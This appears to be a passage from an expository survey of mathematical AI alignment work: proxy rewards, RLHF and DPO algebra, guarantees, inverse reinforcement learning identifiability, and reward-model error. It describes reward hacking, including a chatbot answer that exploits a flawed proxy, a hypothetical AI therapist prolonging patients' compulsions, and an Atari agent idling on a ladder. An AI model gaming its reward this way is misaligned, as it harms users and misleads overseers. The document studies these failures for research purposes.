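# Mathematical approaches to AI alignment: optimisation, control theory and statistical learning theory

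## The three alignment problems and the mathematics applied to them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Developers usually build modern systems by choosing a numerical score and running a training procedure that adjusts the system until the score is high, rather than by writing out the behaviour they want. This causes much of the difficulty, because if the score omits some part of good behaviour, the system will learn it only by chance.

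*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, treats preventing AI harms as partly a mathematical problem. It leaves the questions of what AI ought to do and who decides to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. Three of the mathematical problems have drawn heavily on the older fields of optimisation, control theory and statistical learning theory: giving a learned system the right objective, limiting the harm when the objective is wrong, and guaranteeing that stated constraints hold.

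### The three problems

Specifying an objective means turning what people want into a quantity a computer can maximise. Levine gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit users. Nobody defines "benefit", and the engineers instead measure time spent on the platform. Content that leaves users angry, misinformed or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention.

The mathematician Santosh Vempala and his co-authors found that almost all tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, according to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*. Suppose that mark is 0 and a correct answer scores 1. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is never worse. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.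 This is positive only when p exceeds one half, so the model does best to abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%. Vempala and his co-authors propose that testers tell the model the scoring rule.

Robustness is a separate problem because nobody expects the written objective to be perfect. It concerns how bad the result can be when the objective is off by some amount, and which training methods keep the damage small. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the written objective and badly on the intended one. Other failures can look similar from outside, including those caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use. A perfect objective would not remove these failures. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that disappoints the mathematicians who use it. The cause is an error in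 the objective if the tool correctly proves a weaker statement than the one they had in mind, or if it owes its high pass rate to a benchmark full of short template problems. The cause is distribution shift if the tool breaks on zero denominators, which were rare in its training data, or if it passed its final test only because the test problems reused substitutions from training.

Some requirements should hold no matter how much the system would gain by breaking them. A robot arm must stay below a certain speed near a person even if working faster would raise its output, and the operator of a chatbot may want a fixed limit on the rate of dangerous answers. If the designer only subtracts a penalty for violations from the score, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Methods for constraints keep the requirement separate from the score. The designer must still determine whether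 training or a runtime safeguard can enforce the requirement, and how strong a guarantee is possible.

### What the three fields study

Optimisation is the study of how to find the best of a set of permitted choices, as measured by a function called the objective. It covers when a best choice exists, what conditions it satisfies, how it changes when the problem changes slightly, and how fast an algorithm approaches it. A common tool is the Lagrange multiplier, a coefficient that turns a limit on some quantity into a penalty in the objective. A trained AI system is the output of an optimisation algorithm, so researchers can use the theory to calculate what perfect training on a given objective would produce, though the theory does not cover how to choose that objective.

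Control theory is the study of systems that run in a loop, in which a controller measures the state of a machine or process, acts on it, then measures again and corrects. Engineers in this field care about stability (whether a disturbance dies out) and robustness (whether the loop still works when their model of the machine is wrong). The course outline *Feedback, Learning, and Adaptation* pairs two classical results on robustness. If a controller for a linear system minimises a quadratic cost and can measure the full state, it stays stable even when its actuators are a good deal stronger than the model assumed, or somewhat weaker. If it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, that guarantee disappears, and an optimal controller can have an arbitrarily small margin of error. Both controllers are optimal for the engineer's model, but only the first is guaranteed to tolerate errors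 in it. Levine gives the simpler example of a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

Statistical learning theory studies what an algorithm can learn from data, how many samples it needs and when an efficient algorithm exists (Wang, 2026, *Topics in Learning Theory*). In the standard setting, a learning algorithm receives examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution and picks a rule from a class of candidates. The theorems bound the gap between the rule's error rate on the sample and its error rate on fresh draws from the same distribution. The bound typically tightens as the sample grows and loosens as the class gets richer. The assumption most likely to fail is that new data come from the same distribution, because users change and optimisation itself changes which answers a system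 produces.

### Policies, rewards and occupancy measures

A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action or answer a in each situation s.

A **Markov decision process** (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward r(s,a) at each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later steps count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The **return** is the discounted sum of rewards,

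r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

and J(π) stands for its expected value under policy π. A chatbot fits the model if the state is the conversation so far and each action adds a word or part of a word. For many purposes it is simpler to treat a whole answer as one action, which leaves an MDP with a single step.

The **occupancy measure** of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

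d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If a policy stays in one state and repeats one action forever, and γ is 0.9, that state-action pair has occupancy 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Expected return is linear in this quantity, and the proof takes a few lines. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at the pair times the reward there. Discounting and adding over time gives

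J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

With bounded rewards and γ below 1 the two sums can change places. The reward r(s,a) is the same at every t, so it comes outside the sum over time, and what is left inside is the occupancy measure:

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a)

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, with one weight per state-action pair. This return is generally not linear in the policy itself, because changing an action changes which states come up later.

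For every state, the total occupancy must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the occupancy flowing in from all state-action pairs. These equations are also linear, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, one of the best understood problems in optimisation. A ceiling on some expected cost adds one more linear inequality, which gives a constrained MDP. Once d is known, the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s is d(s,a) divided by the total occupancy of s, wherever that total is positive. If the reward function contains an error e(s,a), the error in expected return is Σ d(s,a) e(s,a). An error at a state-action pair that the policy never reaches adds nothing to this sum until further training produces a policy that reaches it.

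The **true reward** scores outcomes as the designer wants them scored, but it is usually unavailable. Developers instead optimise the system for a **proxy reward**, which is a written or learned function. **Regret** is how much less true reward the trained policy achieves than the best available policy.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways. Answer A is sound, answer B is evasive, and answer C harms the user but earns the highest proxy score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy reward. Before optimisation, the chatbot follows a **base policy**. Later training starts from this policy, and developers may keep the chatbot close to it.

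| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B (evasive) | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| C (exploiting) | 0.01 | 2 | −5 |

With a single step, the occupancy of each answer is its probability. The base policy's true value is 0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 0 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.55, and its proxy value is 0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.62. Always giving A would earn a true reward of 1, so the base policy's regret is 0.45. The two reward functions agree on 99% of the base policy's answers, so a developer who checked the proxy on a handful of them would probably find nothing wrong.

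Developers also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy π from the base policy π₀. The **KL divergence** is the expected log ratio of the two distributions, with the expectation under the new one:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The **chi-squared divergence** is the expected squared ratio minus one, with the expectation under the base policy:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y)]² − 1

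The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the policies coincide and positive otherwise, but chi-squared increases much more when a policy moves to answers that are rare under the base policy. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of log(1/0.60) = 0.51 from the base policy and a chi-squared divergence of 1/0.60 − 1 = 0.67. For a policy that always gives C, they are log(1/0.01) = 4.61 and 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The move to C is therefore about nine times as far as the move to A by KL, and about 150 times as far by chi-squared.

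### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

These definitions all apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reading list for Aaron Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, starts with two papers on RLHF, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) and *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). For a language model, the procedure has three steps.

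1. *Collect comparisons.* The base policy, a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and usually from sample answers, produces two or more answers to the same prompt. A person marks which is better.

2. *Fit a reward model.* Developers assume the **Bradley-Terry model**, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))). They choose the reward function under which the recorded choices are most likely, and it becomes the proxy reward. In the three-answer example, C has a proxy reward one point above A. Such a gap would come out of data in which people picked C over A about 73% of the time, say because C is persuasive and its harm is hard to spot.

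3. *Optimise the policy.* A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

For each prompt, the objective in the last step is to choose π so as to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the proxy reward and β is a positive number that sets the price of movement. This problem has an exact solution:

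π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of an answer y is proportional to its base probability π₀(y) times exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its proxy reward.

To see why, let q(y) be the right-hand side. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves β log Z − β KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = q.

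When β is very large, the new policy stays near the base policy. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest proxy reward among those the base policy can produce. Answers the base policy cannot produce keep probability zero whatever the value of β. Between these extremes, the formula multiplies the base policy's odds of one answer against another by exp(reward difference/β), so a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

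*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), also on Roth's list, uses the same algebra in reverse. The rearranged equation gives the reward in terms of the policy. The awkward constant β log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of reward differences, which are all the Bradley-Terry model needs. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

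In practice, training may stop well short of this solution, because it adjusts a neural network in small steps from sampled answers. The more serious weakness is that the formula does not include the true reward. It gives the best policy for the proxy, under a given penalty for moving away from the starting model, whether the proxy is good or bad.

### Three strengths of guarantee

People use "guarantee" for promises of very different strength. The Fields Academy graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* includes a week on guarantees, which contrasts worst-case guarantees with statistical ones. Statistical guarantees are worth dividing further.

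- **In every case.** The chatbot never gives answer C, whatever the prompt, within some defined set of prompts. Control theory and formal verification aim at results like this. The proof covers a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and is worth as much as the model.

- **With a stated probability.** A tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 2% of answers are C. There are two probabilities here. The 2% concerns future answers, and the 95% allows for the chance that the tester drew an unrepresentative sample. Learning theory mostly supplies results of this form, and they lapse if future prompts come from a different distribution.

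- **On average.** The expected true reward is at least 0.55. Expected return is an average, so this is what a result about optimising it normally delivers.

Policies with the same average reward can give the harmful answer, C, at very different rates. The base policy in the example earns 0.55 and gives C 1% of the time. A policy that gives A with probability 0.925 and C with probability 0.075 also earns 0.925 − 0.375 = 0.55, but gives C more than seven times as often. This is the highest probability of C that any policy over these three answers can have with that average, because C scores six points less than A, the average is 0.45 below A's score, and 0.45/6 = 0.075. If the operator mainly cares how often C occurs, the average gives only a loose upper bound.

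### Who works on this now

Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal that summer, and Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September 2026. Its stated aim, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks and to spur ways of addressing them. Tsimerman is its scientific director. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with developers of the most advanced models. The first US$10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

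Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I fear for our safety"), an interview with Tsimerman in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, adds that MAISI is a non-profit, is still looking for funders, and is recruiting dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Its first research semester begins in January 2027. MAISI will work with OpenAI and with other laboratories and safety organisations. Press accounts differ on Tsimerman's link to OpenAI. Hemmadi reports that he is taking leave from Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI, while Jackson reports that he announced the job and then founded the institute instead. Tsimerman (2026) has since made his argument to general readers in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, which calls mathematics critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations.

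Universities have started to teach this material. Roth's course runs from 25 August to 7 December 2026 and has five parts. It begins with RLHF as a way of aggregating the preferences of people who disagree, then covers preference optimisation, predictions that support good decisions, oversight (including debate between AI systems and when a machine should let people switch it off), and competition among AI providers. Much of this comes from economics and game theory, and the listed topics do not include control theory. Levine maintains a public collection of open problems for researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a research agenda in learning theory.

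## What behaviour and preferences reveal about a reward function

A developer who could watch a person act indefinitely, or ask them to make any number of comparisons, would avoid errors from finite data but might still be unable to determine the person's reward function, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. A reward is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. Most results in this area describe the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data.

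### Inferring a reward from behaviour

**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain a given policy, usually a person's, whereas reinforcement learning produces a policy from a given reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing the controller that minimises it. Economists took up similar questions about utility functions in the 1970s. A developer who only wants to reproduce the person's behaviour in the same setting can copy the policy and ignore the reward. The reward matters when the setting changes and the old policy no longer applies.

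Ng and Russell (2000) gave one of the earliest treatments in machine learning of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. They assumed a person who acts optimally in an MDP with finitely many states, and showed that many reward functions fit the person's behaviour. A constant reward always fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, they used a linear programme that selects the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This is a sensible way to break ties, but the person's actual reward need not have that property.

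### Potential shaping

It would be easy to exclude constant rewards by hand. A larger family of equivalent rewards comes from **potential shaping**. Let the reward r(s,a,s′) depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a, choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and set

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that r and r′ have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities. Over a whole trajectory the added terms sum to

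Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

because each step's γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the next step's subtraction, and discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount.

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a workshop. At each step it either stays or crosses to the other room. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the workshop and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that Φ is −20 in the hall and 0 in the workshop.

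| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hall | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 | 2 |
| Hall to workshop | 0 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| Stay in workshop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Workshop to hall | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18 | −18 |

A robot that starts in the hall and stays there has an original return of 0 and a shaped return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If it crosses and then works forever, the original return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the shaped return is 20 + 9 = 29. Crossing is better by 9 under both reward functions. But the shaped reward per step is higher for idling in the hall than for working, so anyone who read it as a list of what the owner values would wrongly conclude that the owner values idling more.

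### How much three kinds of behaviour determine

Let Q\*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Most IRL methods assume one of three links between reward and behaviour:

- **Optimal** behaviour uses only the actions with the highest Q\*.
- **Boltzmann-rational** behaviour gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/κ), where κ is a positive noise level. The person sometimes errs, but costly errors are rarer.
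- **Maximum-causal-entropy** behaviour maximises expected return plus κ times the discounted entropy, or randomness, of the action choices. The probabilities have the same exponential form, but with a "soft" version of Q\* that also counts the entropy still to come.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit a maximum-causal-entropy policy π when the reward depends only on s and a. Choose any function v of the state, and the reward

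r(s,a) = κ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces π, with v as its value function (the best achievable sum of future reward and entropy from each state). No other rewards do. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over next states, so shaping accounts for the whole ambiguity. A count of unknowns agrees with this. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers and n remain free. For the two-room robot, two of the four rewards' degrees of freedom remain.

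If the reward may also depend on the next state, there is another ambiguity. Reward can be moved between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward, and a transition that never happens can have any reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies both determine the reward up to these changes and potential shaping, with no other ambiguity.

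Optimal behaviour reveals far less about a reward function than noisy behaviour does. It is consistent with any value function, and with any rewards under which the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and the other actions achieve less. How much less can't be inferred, because an optimal person never takes those actions. A person who behaves noisily sometimes does, and how often they take each one depends on how much value it loses.

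In the three-answer example, suppose an expert is Boltzmann-rational with κ = 1 and the true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C. They write A 73.0% of the time, B 26.8% and C 0.18%. The log-odds equal the reward gaps, 1 between A and B and 5 between B and C, so an observer learns the rewards up to an additive constant. An optimal expert always writes A. This rules out the proxy reward used earlier, which puts C above A, but it is consistent with a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C. If A later becomes unavailable, perhaps because the chatbot cannot look up a fact it needs, a system optimised for that reward gives the harmful answer, C.

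### When the ambiguity is harmless

A developer might reply that any reward that fits the data will do for training if all such rewards have the same optimal policy.

The reply is correct if the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that when the data come from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent, every reward that fits the data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. When the data come from an optimal agent, all the rewards that fit have the same best policies, provided the observer sees every optimal action, but they generally rank the other policies differently.

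However, the guarantee covers only the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the person acted. If the robot uses the shaped reward from the table with a discount factor of 0.99, idling in the hall forever returns 2/0.01 = 200, while crossing and working returns 20 + 0.99 × 100 = 119. The best policy for the shaped reward is therefore to idle, which earns a true reward of zero, the lowest possible.

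A much smaller change in the discount factor can cause the same failure, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. If Φ is −100 in the hall, the shaped reward is 10 for staying there and 100 for crossing to the workshop. This reward still leads to optimal behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.91, idling returns 10/0.09 = 111.1 and crossing to work returns 100 + 0.91 × 11.1 = 110.1, so the robot idles.

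A fitted reward can also fail when a change in dynamics produces transitions that the observer never saw. In the original building the robot always gets through the door, so its behaviour gives no evidence about the reward for trying to leave the hall and failing. Suppose the fitted reward for this is 1,000. In a new building the door sticks on 1% of attempts to leave the hall, which adds 10 to the expected reward of each attempt. With γ still at 0.9, the best policy for the fitted reward is to cross back and forth forever, which again earns a true reward of zero.

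Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all between the two environments, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour have the wrong optimal policies in the new one. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as there is some state where the choice of action affects what state comes next. They also define a distance between rewards that ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. After a change of environment, however slight, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can be the maximum distance apart.

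These are worst cases over every reward that fits. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to assign a reward of 1,000 to something it had never observed. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), notes that some negative results disappear when the possible rewards are restricted enough. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But such a restriction is an extra assumption about the person, and the observer cannot use behaviour in the original environment to choose between it and another that fits equally well.

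### Observing more than one environment

The robot's original and shaped rewards predict the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 and different behaviour at 0.99. An observer who saw it act under both could tell them apart. Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about two maximum-causal-entropy agents that share a reward but differ in discount factor, transition probabilities or both. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown value function. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

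κ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = κ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

With n states and k actions, this is a set of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding suitable constants to v₁ and v₂ always gives another solution. If solutions can differ in no other way, the data determine the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour in this setting. For the two-room robot, any two different discount factors are enough. In general, the actions must differ enough in their effects on what happens next.

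*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and separately treats the case where only the discount factor varies. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can choose the environments. The paper distinguishes superficial ambiguity, which comes from writing the same preferences in different ways, from ambiguity that a suitable experiment would remove. An observer who can choose environments freely can identify a reward on d states to accuracy ε from a number of environments that grows only like log(d/ε).

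These theorems assume that the person has the same reward in every environment and that the observer knows the discount factors and transition probabilities. People cannot adopt a new discount factor on request, so in practice most of the variation would have to come from the environment. The environments also have to differ substantially. If two are nearly alike, the linear equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

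### When the model of the person is wrong

Real people fit none of the three standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, more steeply over short delays than long ones, and are often sensitive to risk. In practice, it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

In their framework, f is the assumed behavioural model, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and g is the function that really produces the person's behaviour. The person has true reward R\*. The learner sees the policy g(R\*) and, given unlimited data, settles on some reward R that explains it under the assumed model, so f(R) = g(R\*). The analyst also chooses when to count two rewards as equivalent. One choice is that they have the same optimal policies, and a stricter one is that they rank all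 policies alike. The model f is then **robust to misspecification** with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the model would be good enough if it were correct.
4. f and g are different.

A lemma makes this easy to apply. If condition 3 holds and f and g differ, f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that turns every reward into an equivalent one. This means the person must behave as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences. This is sufficient because the learner finds an R with f(R) = f(t(R\*)). By condition 3, R is then equivalent to t(R\*), which is equivalent to R\*.

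From the lemma, Skalse and Abate derive which errors each model tolerates:

| Assumed model | If only the optimal policies must be right | If the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Behaviour the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong noise level only |

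Suppose the expert in the three-answer example writes A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, because C is quick to write. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with κ = 1 puts A 1.8 points above B and 0.7 above C. It correctly identifies A as the best answer, as stated in the table, but it ranks C above B even though C is actually five points worse.

Assuming the wrong noise level only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which doesn't change any ranking. The scale can still matter in RLHF, where a fixed coefficient β weights the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β, so the policy moves further from the base policy than the developer intended.

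Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. None of the three models is robust to either, except in the trivial case where actions never affect the next state, and Skalse and Abate argue that most natural alternatives would have the same weakness. For example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 treats rewards that differ by shaping at 0.91 as interchangeable, but they are not interchangeable for a person who discounts at 0.9. In the 2023 paper, they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result. Their later work finds that even a mild error in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a practical problem for IRL because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

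One could also try to learn the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that if the model and the reward are learned together from a single stream of behaviour, with a preference for simple explanations, there are always degenerate solutions. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did. In a more encouraging 2021 experiment, described by Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues also found that misspecified models can cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

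### Comparisons that confuse means with ends

Chatbot developers mostly use comparisons rather than demonstrations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine every difference in reward between those answers, but leave one constant per prompt undetermined. If a whole answer is treated as a single step, these constants are harmless because the policy does not choose its prompts. In a long conversation, each answer influences the next prompt, so the policy has an incentive to bring about situations whose constants happen to be high.

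Comparing longer stretches of behaviour can help to fix these constants, but then it matters what people judge when they see a stretch that stops partway. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study raters who count a trajectory's prospects as well as the rewards already earned. If the trajectory ends in state s_T, such a rater scores it as

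r(s₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

where V(s) is the expected future reward from s under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with this score in place of the reward. The standard learning method assumes that the score contains only rewards.

Suppose raters compare single transitions from the same starting state, one leading to s and the other to u. The reward of the starting state cancels, so the rater's log-odds are V(s) − V(u), the difference in value between the two states. The learner treats these log-odds as the difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the states together, then even with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant rather than the true reward.

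Marklund and colleagues show what this can lead to with an MDP of three states, in which the aim is to maximise average reward per step:

- The *common state* pays 0. The agent can stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The *instrumental goal* pays −1. The agent can stay, or move on with certainty.
- The *terminal goal* pays a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

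The best policy always moves. It spends a share ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at each goal, so its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is 0.97. Setting V to 0 in the common state gives V = 100 − 0.97 = 99.03 at the terminal goal and V = 99.03 − 1 − 0.97 = 97.06 at the instrumental goal. If V is the learned reward, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 97.06 per step, while an agent that always moves collects 1.92 per step on average. The optimised policy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 here.

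Suppose the learned reward is (1 − w)r + wV, up to scaling and a constant, where w is the degree of confusion between reward and value. The main theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however slight, every optimal policy for the learned reward earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses M above 9/w² and ε below w/3, but with the numbers above, this already happens when w is just over 2%. At 3%, the learned reward is 1.94 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and 1.00 for moving.

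Adding the value V to the reward is very harmful, but potential shaping with Φ = V is harmless because it adds reward when the agent reaches a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If the agent stays put, the two terms cancel (exactly so for long-run averages), so it gains nothing by waiting. A reward that simply includes V gives the agent that value again at every step.

The theorem covers only this one MDP, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real learned rewards. They expect similar failures where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a promising state that gives less reward than average. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value short periods of abstaining from a compulsion. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist scores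 best by prompting short abstentions indefinitely.

An older experiment fits the pattern. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned reward was high near the top. The trained agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues have since explained how such behaviour can arise even when data is plentiful, but they leave measuring its frequency in realistic settings to future work.

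## Learning a reward model from a finite set of comparisons

The ambiguities described in the previous section remain however much data a developer collects. A finite set of comparisons also adds estimation error to the fitted reward, and this error can be very large for answers that rarely appear in the data. The comparisons usually come from many people, whose combined preferences may not fit any single reward.

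### Maximum-likelihood fitting

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. Maximum-likelihood fitting minimises a loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded choices:

L(r) = −Σᵢ log σ(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ))

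where wᵢ is the answer the person preferred in comparison i and lᵢ is the one they rejected. If the model puts the preferred answer 6 points ahead, the comparison adds only 0.002 to the loss. If it puts that answer 6 points behind, the comparison adds about 6.

When there are only two answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins equals the observed share. If 73 people out of 100 prefer y, the fitted reward difference is log(73/27) = 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. If all 100 prefer y, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it. In practice, developers therefore limit the size of the rewards.

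### Error shrinks only where there are data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for rewards of the form r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). Here φ(s,a) is a fixed list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and the answer. For a chatbot, they usually come from the language model with its last layer removed. The developer fits only the d weights in θ. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ\*. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

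‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. (If the data leave some weights undetermined, the full statement adds a small correction to both sides.) The number γ falls exponentially as the permitted range of rewards grows. This is because people nearly always choose the same way when the gap is large, and their choices then reveal little about its exact size.

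The norm on the left is easy to misread as the ordinary distance between the two sets of weights. Its square is actually the average, over the n pairs that people compared, of the squared error in the reward difference:

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ [(r̂(wᵢ) − r̂(lᵢ)) − (r\*(wᵢ) − r\*(lᵢ))]²

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the typical error on pairs like those in the data. If the two answers in every pair have the same value for some feature, an error in that feature's weight adds nothing to the norm, so the bound does not limit that error. **Coverage** is how well the comparisons represent the answers that the optimised policy will produce.

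For a single prompt with a few answers, coverage can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two that people have compared. If the lines connect all the points, enough data will determine every reward difference. If an answer has no line to it, its fitted reward could be anything.

### Coverage in the three-answer example

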